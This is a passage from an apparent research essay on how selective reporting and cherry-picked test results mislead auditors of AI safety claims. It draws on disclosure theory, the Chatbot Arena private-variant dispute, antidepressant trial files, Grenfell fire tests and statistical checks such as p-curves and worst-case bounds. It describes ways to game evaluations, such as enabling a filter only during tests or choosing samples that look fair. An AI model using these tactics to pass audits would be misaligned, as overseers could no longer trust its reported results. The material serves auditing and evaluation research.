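Standard deviations are only a rough guide, and Di Tillio and colleagues prove the result for a stricter measure of accuracy. With normal noise, a reader who must accept or reject a system can set a pass mark for the selected score that accepts as many bad systems as before and rejects fewer good ones. If F(x) is the chance that the noise falls below x, the chance that the best of k noise values falls below x is F(x)^k. A larger k always helps the reader if log(−log F(x)) is concave in x and always hurts if it is convex. It makes no difference only for Gumbel noise, for which the function is linear. As k grows without limit, a reader facing normal noise comes to decide as well as if they knew the true quality, but this never happens with exponential noise.

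Heavy selection does much more harm when results are just passes and failures, as many safety results are. Farina and colleagues show that when a result can take only a limited number of values, the published results become worthless as the number to choose from grows, because eventually everyone can find enough top results to publish. But a little selection can still help the reader. In their example, a sender knows whether an urn is red or yellow and shows a reader some of the balls drawn from it. Each ball is marked with a letter from A to D, and As make up 45% of the balls in a red urn and 10% in a yellow one. The sender wants the reader to think the urn is red.

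When the sender shows three balls and drew only three, the predicted correlation between the urn's colour and the reader's guess is 0.70. It rises to 0.85 if the sender picks the best three of ten, but drops to 0.24 for the best three of 50. Ten draws include at least three As about 90% of the time from a red urn and 7% from a yellow one, so a sender's failure to show three As is strong evidence of a yellow urn. With 50 draws, even a yellow urn yields at least three As about 89% of the time.

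### Knowing the motive but not the number

The reader could correct for selection in all these examples because they knew how many results the sender had. Without that number, a sceptical reader knows only the direction of the error. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the published score is 2.5. A reader with no other information would put the system's quality at 2.5 if the developer ran the test once, at about 1 if the score is the best of ten, and at about 0 if it is the best of 100. The extra precision of a selected score is far too small to make up for the uncertainty this could create.

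The auditor with the 100 passes has the same problem. Suppose, as before, that a safe system fails 1% of cases and an unsafe one 20%. The auditor is now certain that the developer selects passes and will publish 100 whenever it has that many. The likelihood ratio in favour of safety then depends on how many cases the developer ran.

| Cases the developer ran | Likelihood ratio for 100 published passes |
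|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 billion |
| 105 | about 130,000 |
| 110 | about 640 |
| 125 | about 1.8 |
| 200 | 1.0 |

An auditor who knew that the developer had run 110 cases would still have strong evidence, despite the cherry-picking and the ten unseen cases. But if the auditor knows only that the developer cherry-picks, they can't tell whether the ratio is 1.8 billion or 1.

Sometimes the reader can infer from the developer's costs how many tests it ran. In one of Di Tillio and colleagues' models, the sender pays for each result it collects, and the reader anticipates how many it will buy. This might work for a cyberattack exercise that takes experts several days. It is much less promising for single prompts, because a developer can run thousands more for very little money.

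### Secret tests after a public one

A developer could try to address concerns about selection by announcing one test in advance and publishing the result whatever it is. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study this approach when the tester can also run more tests in secret and publish only the results it likes. Their motivating example is drug companies, which register some trials in advance but sometimes conceal the results of later ones.

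Secrecy about extra tests does no harm if everyone knows the maximum number a developer can run. A developer that can run at most three more can run three pointless ones and publish them all, so the reader knows it had no capacity left for a hidden test. This works only if outsiders can confirm the limit, for example through a record that caps the number of hidden runs. A developer testing its own system on its own computers doesn't normally have a limit that outsiders can confirm.

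The correction fails when the reader is unsure of the maximum. In Dai and colleagues' main example, the reader has three possible actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. For example, a customer could reject a developer's system, try it in a pilot or adopt it fully. The customer rejects it if the chance that it is safe is below 1/3, adopts it if the chance is above 2/3, and otherwise runs a pilot. Suppose the public test leaves the chance at 1/2, which would mean a pilot. A developer with a spare secret test that settles the question would run it, publish a safe result to get 3 instead of 2, and hide an unsafe result in the hope of keeping the 2. The customer can anticipate this, so when the developer publishes nothing more, the customer has reason to think that the chance is lower than 1/2.

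Dai and colleagues call a belief non-credible if the sender could gain by revealing more to a reader who holds it. In this example, any belief that puts the chance of safety strictly between 0 and 2/3 is non-credible. The developer has nothing to gain from revealing more at 3/4, because the customer already adopts the system, or at 0, because no further test could help.

Suppose that one system in four is safe. If secret tests were impossible, the developer's best public test would pass every safe system and two thirds of the unsafe ones. A pass would raise the chance of safety to 1/3, just enough for a pilot. Now suppose that half of all developers can run one decisive test in secret. Those with safe systems publish the result, so a developer that passes the public test and publishes nothing more has only a 1/5 chance of having a safe system. The customer rejects that system, even if the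 developer had no secret test, because the developer can't prove that it had none.

A developer can adapt by choosing a different public test, but it can't recover the whole loss. With these numbers, Dai and colleagues' formula gives the developer an average payoff of at most about 1.31, compared with 1.5 if secret tests were impossible and 0.75 if it published a test that fully revealed whether the system was safe. The developer loses nothing if the customer is certain that every developer has a secret test, or certain that none does. More generally, they prove that a sender can keep nearly all its persuasive power when the reader is almost sure of the maximum number of extra tests. Some loss is unavoidable if the best public test leaves the reader with a non-credible belief and the reader's uncertainty is spread over enough possible maximums. A little uncertainty is sometimes harmless,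 as in their example with four actions and two possible maximums, where the sender loses nothing.

This is a loss to the developer, but the customer may benefit, because the developer's best public test in the example was a weak one, designed to get unsafe systems into pilots. When there is no upper limit on the number of secret tests the developer might have, in one possible equilibrium it reveals the truth from the start. So a developer that wants readers to believe moderately good news has a reason to let someone count its tests.

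Arieli and Stewart reached a more hopeful conclusion for senders in a similar model, finding at least one equilibrium that preserves all the sender's persuasive power. Dai and colleagues trace the disagreement to how a reader may respond to an unexpected disclosure. Arieli and Stewart's definition of equilibrium allows the reader to keep doubting that a system is safe after seeing proof that it is, which removes the sender's incentive to look for proof in secret. Dai and colleagues rule out such doubt, which better suits an auditor who can check the proof.

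### Are people sceptical enough?

The theory assumes that readers calculate correctly, and laboratory experiments suggest that many don't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were correct on average.

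Degan, Li and Xie (2023) tested selection more directly in *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence*. Their working paper, *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2019), gives the design and figures. A project consisted of two bins of 50 balls, each bin entirely red or entirely blue with equal probability. Each red ball was worth one point. The sender chose one bin to show to a decision-maker, who either took the project or kept a fixed sum of 10, 40 or 70 points. In half the rounds, the sender first learned the colour of one bin. To win approval, senders should show the bin whose colour they knew if it was red and the other bin if it was blue, and they did so 83.9% of the time.

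When the sender has no private information, the project is worth 75 points on average if the sender shows a red bin and 25 if the bin is blue. When the sender chooses which bin to show, these averages fall to about 67 and 0, because a sender would show a blue bin only if they knew the other was blue too. A rational decision-maker should therefore switch from accepting to rejecting in two situations. In some sessions, a computer played the sender and always followed the self-serving rule.

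| What the decision-maker saw | Accepted with a human sender: no selection, then selection | Accepted with a computer sender: no selection, then selection |
|---|---|---|
| Red bin, 70 points to give up | 51%, then 46% | 65%, then 46% |
| Blue bin, 10 points to give up | 60%, then 43% | 88%, then 37% |

All four acceptance rates should have dropped to zero. Both falls were statistically significant with the computer sender, but neither was with human senders. Knowing the sender's rule for certain may have helped, though nearly half the decision-makers' choices in the red case were still wrong. Some of the errors probably had other causes, since many people also rejected the red project when accepting was correct. The groups were small, with 18 decision-makers facing human senders and 18 facing the computer.

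Senders gained from these mistakes. When the decision-maker had 70 points to give up, the ability to select raised senders' expected payoff from 29 to 34 points out of 100. Theory had predicted a fall, because a rational decision-maker would stop accepting. Decision-makers' own payoff fell slightly at that level, from 69.9 points to 68.4, but rose from 54.2 to 57.3 when they had 40 points to give up. As Di Tillio and colleagues' theory allows, selected evidence was sometimes more useful than random evidence, even to people who didn't interpret it perfectly.

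Farina and colleagues ran their urn game with 414 students, who each played 30 rounds. Depending on the version, senders could show at most one ball or at most three, and they had either just that many to choose from, or 10, or 50. Senders with a single ball disclosed it only 66% of the time. When they could show one ball from 10 or 50, they almost always did, and it was usually a very good one. Receivers became more sceptical as the number available rose, but their guesses remained too high in every version. They made mistakes of similar size about hidden and selected evidence, but selection caused more error overall because it was much more common.

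Farina and colleagues point out that requiring a developer to publish a set number of results achieves little when the sender has many to choose from, because it already fills every available slot. They also found that a minority of senders avoided showing misleadingly good balls from a yellow urn, which made communication more informative than the theory predicted, although a reader who sees three As can't tell whether the sender belonged to that minority.

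In another experiment, reported in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could disclose two attributes instead of one revealed more unfavourable information. These senders expected readers to be warier of missing information, particularly when a sender had disclosed only one of the two attributes, but readers were no warier.

Farina and colleagues told every player how many balls the sender had to choose from, so that wrong guesses about the number couldn't explain the results. They acknowledge that in many real situations only the sender knows this number. Their main predictions about the effect of more selection still hold in a simplified version of their model where the number is random and hidden from the receiver, but that receiver knows how likely each number is. Players in the experiment also saw the urn's true colour and all the sender's balls after every round, whereas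 an auditor may never learn what a developer left out.

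## How much has hidden selection distorted results where it was later uncovered?

In a few fields, people have recovered the missing material and measured how much its omission changed the results, though an auditor may never learn what a given developer left out. The best measurements come from drug trials, because a regulator kept the complete record. The case closest to AI safety testing is a chatbot leaderboard, where outsiders could count the hidden attempts but not see their scores.

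### Private variants on a chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model turns these votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models. Between January and March 2025 they also collected about 5,800 contests themselves, recording the anonymous models' answers about their own identity. They traced 27 private variants to Meta, tested in the run-up to its release of Llama 4, and ten to Google. Including the separate image leaderboard, Meta's total was 43. Developers could test many variants at once, see the scores privately and publish only the one they preferred.

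Nobody outside has measured how much Meta gained by choosing among its private variants, because Singh and colleagues could not see those variants' scores. Their paper instead simulates the gain and gives two inconsistent figures, about 100 points from testing ten variants and about 50 points from testing twenty. LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, and that the researchers had chosen this amount arbitrarily. Its own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

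The two sides were partly measuring different things. A variant can come first because it was lucky in the votes or because voters really prefer it. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error of a score is about 6 points, so the luckiest of 27 equally good variants would score about 13 points too high on average, which is close to the operator's figure. The simulation by Singh and colleagues also let the variants differ in true strength, which can add much more to the top score.

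LMArena thinks that gains of this second kind are legitimate, since a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That seems right if the public then gets the model that won. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta had customised its Llama 4 entry to please human voters and should have made this clearer. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A high score for the customised version gave customers little information about the model they could download.

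Singh and colleagues also ran a small live experiment. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. LMArena replied that the error ranges for the identical copies overlap, so the difference between them is just noise. This is true, but a developer that keeps the higher of two scores benefits from that noise. Two pairs are too few to estimate the average gain, and both sides have a stake in the dispute. LMArena runs the leaderboard, and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on it.

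Small gains matter when models' scores are this close. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden variants a lead can withstand. It found that 391 of 394 leads between neighbouring models on another leaderboard lacked statistical support even before accounting for selection.

The operator has since changed some of its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model tested anonymously before release now carries a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after release. A developer that wants a score published just before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. But developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't like. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be made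 public and for a fixed limit on private variants, such as three at a time, but Arena has adopted neither proposal. Private testing is also routine. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests alongside some 400 public models.

Fresh votes are a good way to correct for luck, because nobody used them to choose the variant. A developer testing the safety of its own system may never run an equivalent second round. Suppose it has 27 versions that each fail 5% of cases, and it tests each version on 100 cases. If the results are independent, the best-scoring version will fail only 1.2 cases on average, so its failure rate will look like about 1% instead of 5%. If the developer then ran that version on 100 new cases, the expected number of failures would be five. The distortion would be smaller if every version were tested on the same cases, since similar versions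 tend to fail the same ones.

Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants because Arena showed them to the public, but outsiders can't count the versions that a company tests internally. Arena moved closer to safety testing in October 2026 by launching an Alignment Index, which ranks models on failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have finished a task, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Its published rules on private variants make no exception for the new index.

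### Antidepressant trials and the regulator's files

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. It must say beforehand how it will analyse the data, then report the results and hand over the raw data afterwards. But it can still choose what to send to medical journals. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared what journals had published about 12 antidepressants with what the FDA had on file.

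The FDA's files covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, which the FDA considered negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. As a result, 94% of the trials in the journals appeared positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive.

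The published trials also made the drugs look stronger. Turner and colleagues measured the benefit as the average difference between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation of their scores. The benefit was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the complete files, so publication inflated it by about a third. The FDA's own numbers for just the published trials give 0.37, so roughly six tenths of the inflation came from leaving trials out and the rest from how the articles presented their results. In the 11 recast trials, the main result, chosen in advance, was not significant. Nine of the articles left it out, and two gave more prominence to a more favourable one.

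Selection exaggerated the benefit of these drugs, but the complete files still showed an advantage over placebo. The sample contains only FDA-approved drugs, so it can't show how selection affects drugs that don't work. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that a standard plot for spotting missing trials looked normal for all 12 drugs, so readers had little chance of noticing the problem themselves.

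Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held the trials back or journals had rejected them. AI developers publish their own system cards, so journal rejection can't explain a missing result. They also have more results to choose from, because a developer can repeat many safety tests in an afternoon, while a drug trial takes months and hundreds of patients. A developer can also decide which measure to put first after seeing the results, which is close to outcome switching in trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments on people using AI, lists the model's specifications, the prompts, the preparation of the data and the analysis as choices that readers often can't see.

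In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants and found less distortion.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Trials the FDA judged positive | 51% | 50% |
| Other trials that journals reported openly | 11% | 47% |
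| Benefit according to journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Benefit according to the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Inflation | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Among the older drugs, 97% of trials that the FDA considered positive were published as positive, as were 31% of the other trials. A favourable article therefore multiplied the odds that the FDA considered the trial positive by only about 3. For the newer drugs the multiplier is about 7.5, though this rests on just two misleadingly reported trials.

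Several things changed between the two groups of drugs. Medical journals began requiring public registration of trials in 2005, and a 2007 US law made both registration and the reporting of results compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major part in the improvement, but add that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of it anyway. The newer trials were also about three times as large, which could have made negative results easier to publish. And because there were only four newer drugs, individual companies strongly affect the results. All eight badly reported trials concerned two of the drugs, and five were unpublished trials of one of them, vilazodone. When the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the inflation for the newer drugs disappeared.

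### What happened when researchers had to commit in advance

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) found a much sharper change in heart research. It covered 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two (8%) did. Researchers had registered outcomes before publication for all of the later trials but none of the earlier ones.

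Registration might explain this by stopping researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. Kaplan and Irvin point out that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to make one of those measures the main outcome, the later trials might have looked nearly as successful as the earlier ones. Unpublished trials are a less likely explanation, because the institute's large trials are nearly always published.

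But every unregistered trial in the sample is older than every registered one, so the comparison can't separate registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials had begun by the time the public registry opened in 2000, so they can't have registered before they started. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall, and the 49-point drop doesn't measure the size of the selection effect.

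A duty to report also has to be enforced. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to post results under the US law. Only 41% had done so within the one-year deadline, and 64% had done so at all. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials, including some that the law did not cover. Researchers had registered 64% of them in advance and posted summary results for 46%. By the time of the 2022 antidepressant study, the government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected. A law requiring AI developers to register their safety tests could easily be just as poorly followed and enforced, especially as a regulator would have trouble discovering an unregistered test without the patients, hospitals and ethics committees that can provide evidence of a drug trial.

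Psychologists have tried a stricter arrangement called a registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone collects the data. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

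That gap is too large to come from chance, but some of it may come from what researchers choose to test. Many registered reports repeat earlier studies that somebody doubted, and a researcher with a risky idea has more reason to want a guarantee of publication. The format also limits both the researcher's freedom to change the analysis and the journal's freedom to reject a dull result. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a developer that committed in advance to its test cases and to publishing the results, whatever they were.

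### When the report leaves out the test conditions

A report that gives a real result but leaves out how the tester obtained it can mislead as badly as one that leaves out whole results. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, whose final report came out in 2024, investigated the 2017 fire that killed 72 people in a London tower block. It could demand internal documents from the companies that made the building's cladding and insulation.

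Celotex, which made most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower, wanted to sell a combustible foam for use on tall buildings. The foam failed a large-scale fire test in early 2014. It passed a second test that May, after Celotex put fire-resisting magnesium oxide boards at critical points on the test rig. Neither the official test report nor Celotex's marketing mentioned the boards. The report came from the Building Research Establishment, an outside testing body that the Grenfell Tower Inquiry also criticised.

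Arconic, which made the cladding panels, knew from its own tests that they burned far more dangerously when folded into hollow cassettes than when riveted flat. The Inquiry found that the company deliberately concealed the extent of this danger from the market. Kingspan, another insulation manufacturer, changed its product but kept relying on a 2005 test of the old version, even though later tests of walls containing the new version had gone disastrously.

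AI developers could do all of these things. The magnesium oxide boards resemble an extra filter that is switched on for the test but missing from the product. Arconic's panels resemble a model that is safe on the developer's own website but much less safe when accessed directly through the programming interface. Kingspan's old test resembles a safety score that is still used after several updates to the model. In each case, rerunning the published test exactly as described would have helped, since the foam without the boards might well have failed. Ordinary cherry-picking is different because most of the selected cases that passed will pass again.

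The Inquiry does not indicate how often this happens. Investigators searched these companies' files because a building had burned down, and nobody has searched the files of manufacturers whose products never caught fire. The findings do show that a report can carry an outside tester's name and still be incomplete.

### Audits that met the standard

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined a written audit standard for software that American crime laboratories use to analyse DNA. The software estimates how strongly a sample from a crime scene points to a particular suspect. Before using it on real cases, a laboratory must test it to establish the range of samples on which it performs acceptably. Judges have excluded results because the sample fell outside this range.

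Jin and colleagues compared five public audit reports with the standard's formal requirements and its stated aims. All five could be read as compliant. However, none limited the software's use based on failures seen in testing, though the standard envisages such limits. The reports also omitted details that an outsider would need to check their claims. The researchers attribute this to the standard's wording, which leaves important terms undefined and uses instructions such as "address" and "consider" that a laboratory can follow with little or no testing.

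This evidence shows what reports leave out, but not how far the omissions changed the results. Nobody recovered the missing details, so the software may work well on the samples in question. Five reports is also a small number, and judging whether a report meets a vague requirement takes some interpretation. The evidence still applies fairly directly to AI, because current proposals for reporting safety tests also rely on checklists. A developer asked to "consider" whether its test cases are representative could comply in one sentence. A requirement to state how many cases it ran and how many it dropped would be harder to meet without giving the numbers.

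*Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) describes audits that went wrong although nobody was trying to hide anything. The researchers wanted to check five well-known safety benchmarks, using two small open models, by altering the test questions and seeing whether the scores moved when they should. For example, a change of layout should not affect the score, but a change of meaning often should. They then recorded the errors in their own software that could have changed the conclusions without showing in the reported figures.

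One alteration relabelled the answer options, but the scoring program never read the new labels. On two benchmarks, every supposedly altered question reached the model unchanged, so the model would have seemed completely unaffected by layout. An earlier check missed this because it examined a different part of the software, where at most 1.8% of questions were unchanged. In another case, a program for extracting answers from the model's text could read only 44% of them and marked the rest wrong, so a reader would have attributed the poor score to the model.

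Li and colleagues applied a six-point checklist to all ten combinations of model and benchmark. None earned a firm conclusion, but none could have, because the team had not yet implemented two of the six checks. The team's experience with its own code shows that such errors occur in tests of language models and that honest testers can make them, but it does not show how common they are elsewhere.

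Unlike hidden selection, these errors do not initially push results in one direction. They can start to if the tester investigates only surprising or unwelcome results, like the engineer who corrected false failures and never looked for false passes. Even careful repairs can introduce new errors, as happened when Li and colleagues fixed the unaltered questions. Their program looked for the answer only among the words to which the model gave the highest probabilities, and when it found none there, it recorded the effect of rewording the question as exactly zero. They caught the mistake by inspecting the underlying probabilities, which an ordinary report would not have included.

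## Can the reported results reveal or bound the selection behind them?

An auditor who has only a developer's report can still look for signs of selection in the results. Statisticians have devised several tests for this, mostly for collections of published studies. The tests compare the results with the pattern honest reporting would produce. They can detect very little in a file of 100 passes, because every entry is the same.

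### Looking for missing results

A funnel plot shows each study as a point, with its estimated effect on one axis and its precision on the other. Large studies should fall close to the true effect and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides of it, forming a funnel. If researchers hold back small studies with disappointing results, one lower corner of the funnel will look empty.

Simmonds (2015), in *Quantifying the risk of error when interpreting funnel plots*, simulated how lopsided a funnel can look by chance. With ten studies, all five of the smallest would have to fall on the same side before a reader could rule out chance at the usual 5% level. With 50 studies, the smallest 25 would have to split at least 18 to 7. Egger's test, the standard formal check, had a 50% chance of detecting the bias only if the bias was extreme or there were many studies, for example over 50. Yet the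 simulated bias should have been fairly easy to detect, because it left whole regions of the funnel empty. So the normal-looking funnel plots for the 12 older antidepressants mean little. A funnel can also be uneven without selective reporting, for example when small trials recruit the patients most likely to benefit. Funnel plots are even harder to apply to a safety report, because they need many estimates of the same quantity and a developer usually publishes one result per test.

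The p-curve, which Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2014) introduced in *P-Curve*, uses only significant results, usually those with a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. When no effect exists, the significant p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. A real effect produces more very small p-values. In studies with a 79% chance of detecting the effect, about 18 p-values fall below 0.01 for each one between 0.04 and 0.05. Researchers who keep reanalysing their data until the p-value falls below 0.05 produce the opposite pattern, with p-values bunched just under 0.05.

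Three studies with p-values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.04 are enough for the p-curve to rule out selective reporting as the only explanation for their results. But a flat curve from a few studies may just mean that there were too few to detect an effect. *What a Decade of P-Curve Tells Us About False-Positive Psychology* (2026) points out that the method tests whether a real effect remains despite selection, not whether anyone selected results. Finding a real effect wouldn't help the auditor much, because the auditor already knows that the system can refuse some dangerous requests.

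Statisticians disagree about whether to use the p-curve. Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, recommend against it, partly because stronger evidence in one study can weaken the overall result. Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, largely accepts that the method can have the flaws they describe but doubts that they matter in practice.

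Some selection can't be detected by any test of the reported results. Suppose every researcher measures an effect eight times and reports only the largest result. If the true effect is always zero, the reported results will vary less than honest results could, and a statistician with enough of them could detect the selection. But *When is p-hacking detectable?* shows that if the true effects vary enough from study to study, the reported results can look exactly like honest reports of larger effects. By contrast, researchers who try again only when they miss the significance threshold always produce a jump in the distribution of reported results at that threshold.

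Even detectable selection takes a lot of data to find. When true effects vary over a range, the share of researchers who select must be large compared with one over the square root of the number of results, which is a tenth for 100 results and a hundredth for 10,000. The same paper proposes a test that will find every detectable kind of selection, given enough data. The test found distortions in a set of 19,155 results from economics journals but none in a set of 17,680 from medical trials. The medical results could still have been selected, since a smooth set of results is weak evidence of honesty.

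### Samples chosen to look representative

A developer that expects these checks can try to pass them. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) considers a lender that publishes some of its past decisions so that outsiders can check whether it treats men and women alike. The paper shows that an unfair lender could choose a sample that looks fair and is hard to tell from a random one. The paper's tests failed to expose the lender even when the outsiders had an independent sample of the real data, which auditors of AI systems rarely have.

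In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) gave the inspector the lender's full dataset and several statistical tests. Larger samples and combinations of tests reduced the unfairness that a company could hide, but didn't eliminate it. However, an inspector with the full dataset can calculate the fairness measure on all of it, so the tests are useful mainly for deciding whether the company tried to mislead anyone.

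An auditor may also know something about what honest results should look like. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies companies that change their system's answers during an audit, and auditors who compare those answers with their own labelled data. It proves that if the company knows what the auditor would find plausible, it can always give answers that look both fair and honest. So the auditor's knowledge helps only while it stays private. An auditor who published a description of a believable safety file would have the same problem.

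A search that finds nothing is also easy to overinterpret. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) looked for a different fault, whether a model had seen the test questions during training, by comparing its accuracy on the published questions with its accuracy on reworded versions. To see how much this comparison would miss, they trained four models on some of the questions. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on the original wording and by 19 on rewordings the models had never seen, so the comparison could show only the 6-point difference. They estimate that the method missed 76% of the effect, with a margin of error from 50% to 113%. Anyone who offers a test for hidden selection should check it the same way, by planting some selection and measuring how much the test finds.

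*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) addresses platforms that recommend harmful posts in a form that an audit scores as mild. The auditor groups equally harmful versions of a post and gives each version the worst score in its group. If the groups are right, a platform gains nothing by switching between versions, so the auditor doesn't need to detect the switching. The paper tests this method only on synthetic data and claims to block only one kind of manipulation, but an auditor can treat missing test results in a similar way.

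### Assuming the worst about the missing cases

Suppose a developer ran 1,000 cases and disclosed 950, of which five failed. The failure rate across all 1,000 cases must be between 0.5% (5 failures), if all 50 missing cases passed, and 5.5% (55 failures), if they all failed. These limits hold whatever the developer's reasons for leaving the cases out.

If a developer ran n cases and disclosed d, of which f failed, the failure rate in the run lies between f/n and (f + n − d)/n. The width of this range is the share of cases the developer did not disclose. To prove by this method that at most 1% of cases failed, the developer must disclose the results of at least 99% of them, and more if any disclosed case failed. It could still keep the prompts confidential, provided the auditor had some other reason to trust the scores. In the story of the 100 passes, an auditor who learned that the developer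 had run 400 cases could conclude only that between 0% and 75% of them failed, when the true figure was 15%.

The upper limit is useless if the number of cases run is unknown. The same 950 results would allow a failure rate of up to 53% if the developer had run 2,000 cases, and up to 91% if it had run 10,000. Similarly, *When is p-hacking detectable?* finds that published results alone can't limit how much selection has exaggerated them without specific assumptions about the selection. It cites earlier work showing that limits are possible if the fraction of results that reached publication is known.

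These limits apply to the cases the developer ran. If those cases were a random sample from a larger pool, the auditor would also have to allow for sampling error, which would raise the 5.5% to just under 7% at 95% confidence. If the developer chose easy cases to begin with, the limits don't apply to harder ones.

### The file-drawer number

When the number of missing results is unknown, readers can still ask how many it would take to overturn the conclusion. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal suggested calculating how many unpublished studies, averaging no effect, would make a statistically significant combined result insignificant. This is called the file-drawer number, after the drawers where researchers leave unpublished studies.

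Suppose ten published studies each find an effect two standard errors above zero, giving each a score of 2. A common way to combine them is to add the scores and divide by the square root of the number of studies, which gives 20/√10, or about 6.3. The result is significant if it exceeds 1.645. With X hidden studies whose scores average zero, the combined score falls to 20/√(10 + X), which drops below 1.645 when X reaches 138. A reader who doubts that anyone could have hidden 138 studies would conclude that the effect is real.

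But the hidden studies probably don't average zero, because researchers hid them for having poor results. If there were no effect and researchers published only the top 5% of studies, the rest would average about 0.11 standard errors below zero. Only 59 of them would then be needed to overturn the result.

Researchers may also report many false results while hiding few studies. Simonsohn and colleagues point out that a researcher can discard unsuccessful analyses instead of whole studies, which undermines the file-drawer calculation. At a 5% error rate, nine false positives should take about 180 studies. *What a Decade of P-Curve Tells Us About False-Positive Psychology* notes that 18 might be enough if researchers have enough freedom in the analysis. The calculation is even less reassuring for AI tests, which are much easier to run and discard than psychology experiments.

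### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Yang and Chen apply the same idea to leaderboards. A developer privately scores k variants of a model and submits the best. The leaderboard then shows M, the submitted variant's score minus a rival's score. Yang and Chen ask how large k could be before luck alone could reasonably explain M.

They start with the case in which luck can do the most without any variant being truly better, which is when all k are exactly as good as the rival. Scores still differ by chance, depending on which questions the test happens to contain. Yang and Chen measure scores in units that give each one a standard deviation of 1 from this source. Let r be the correlation between two variants' scores and s the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's. The probability that the lead exceeds some value m is then

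Pr(M > m) = E[1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − r))^k].

G is the luck that all the variants share. It includes the rival's luck, because bad luck for the rival increases every variant's lead. G is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 + r − 2s. Once G is fixed, only each variant's own independent luck still varies, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, gives the chance that one variant's lead stays below m. Raising this to the power k gives the chance that all k leads do, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one exceeds m. E averages this chance over the possible values of G.

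The correlation r matters because similar variants tend to get the same questions right. Testing 27 identical variants would be no different from testing one. If the variants gave 27 independent chances of a false positive, each at a 5% error rate, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^27, or 75%. With r at 0.56 and s at 0.5, the formula gives about 35%. Bringing this back to 5% would require a lead of at least 2.68 standard errors instead of 1.645. Yang and Chen find that 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on r. They use 27 because that many private variants were traced to Meta, though on a different leaderboard.

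Outsiders know neither k nor r, so Yang and Chen plot the largest k for which the lead would still be significant at each assumed minimum correlation between variants. The table gives some points on this curve for the top model on the original Open LLM Leaderboard, which led by 2.61 standard errors.

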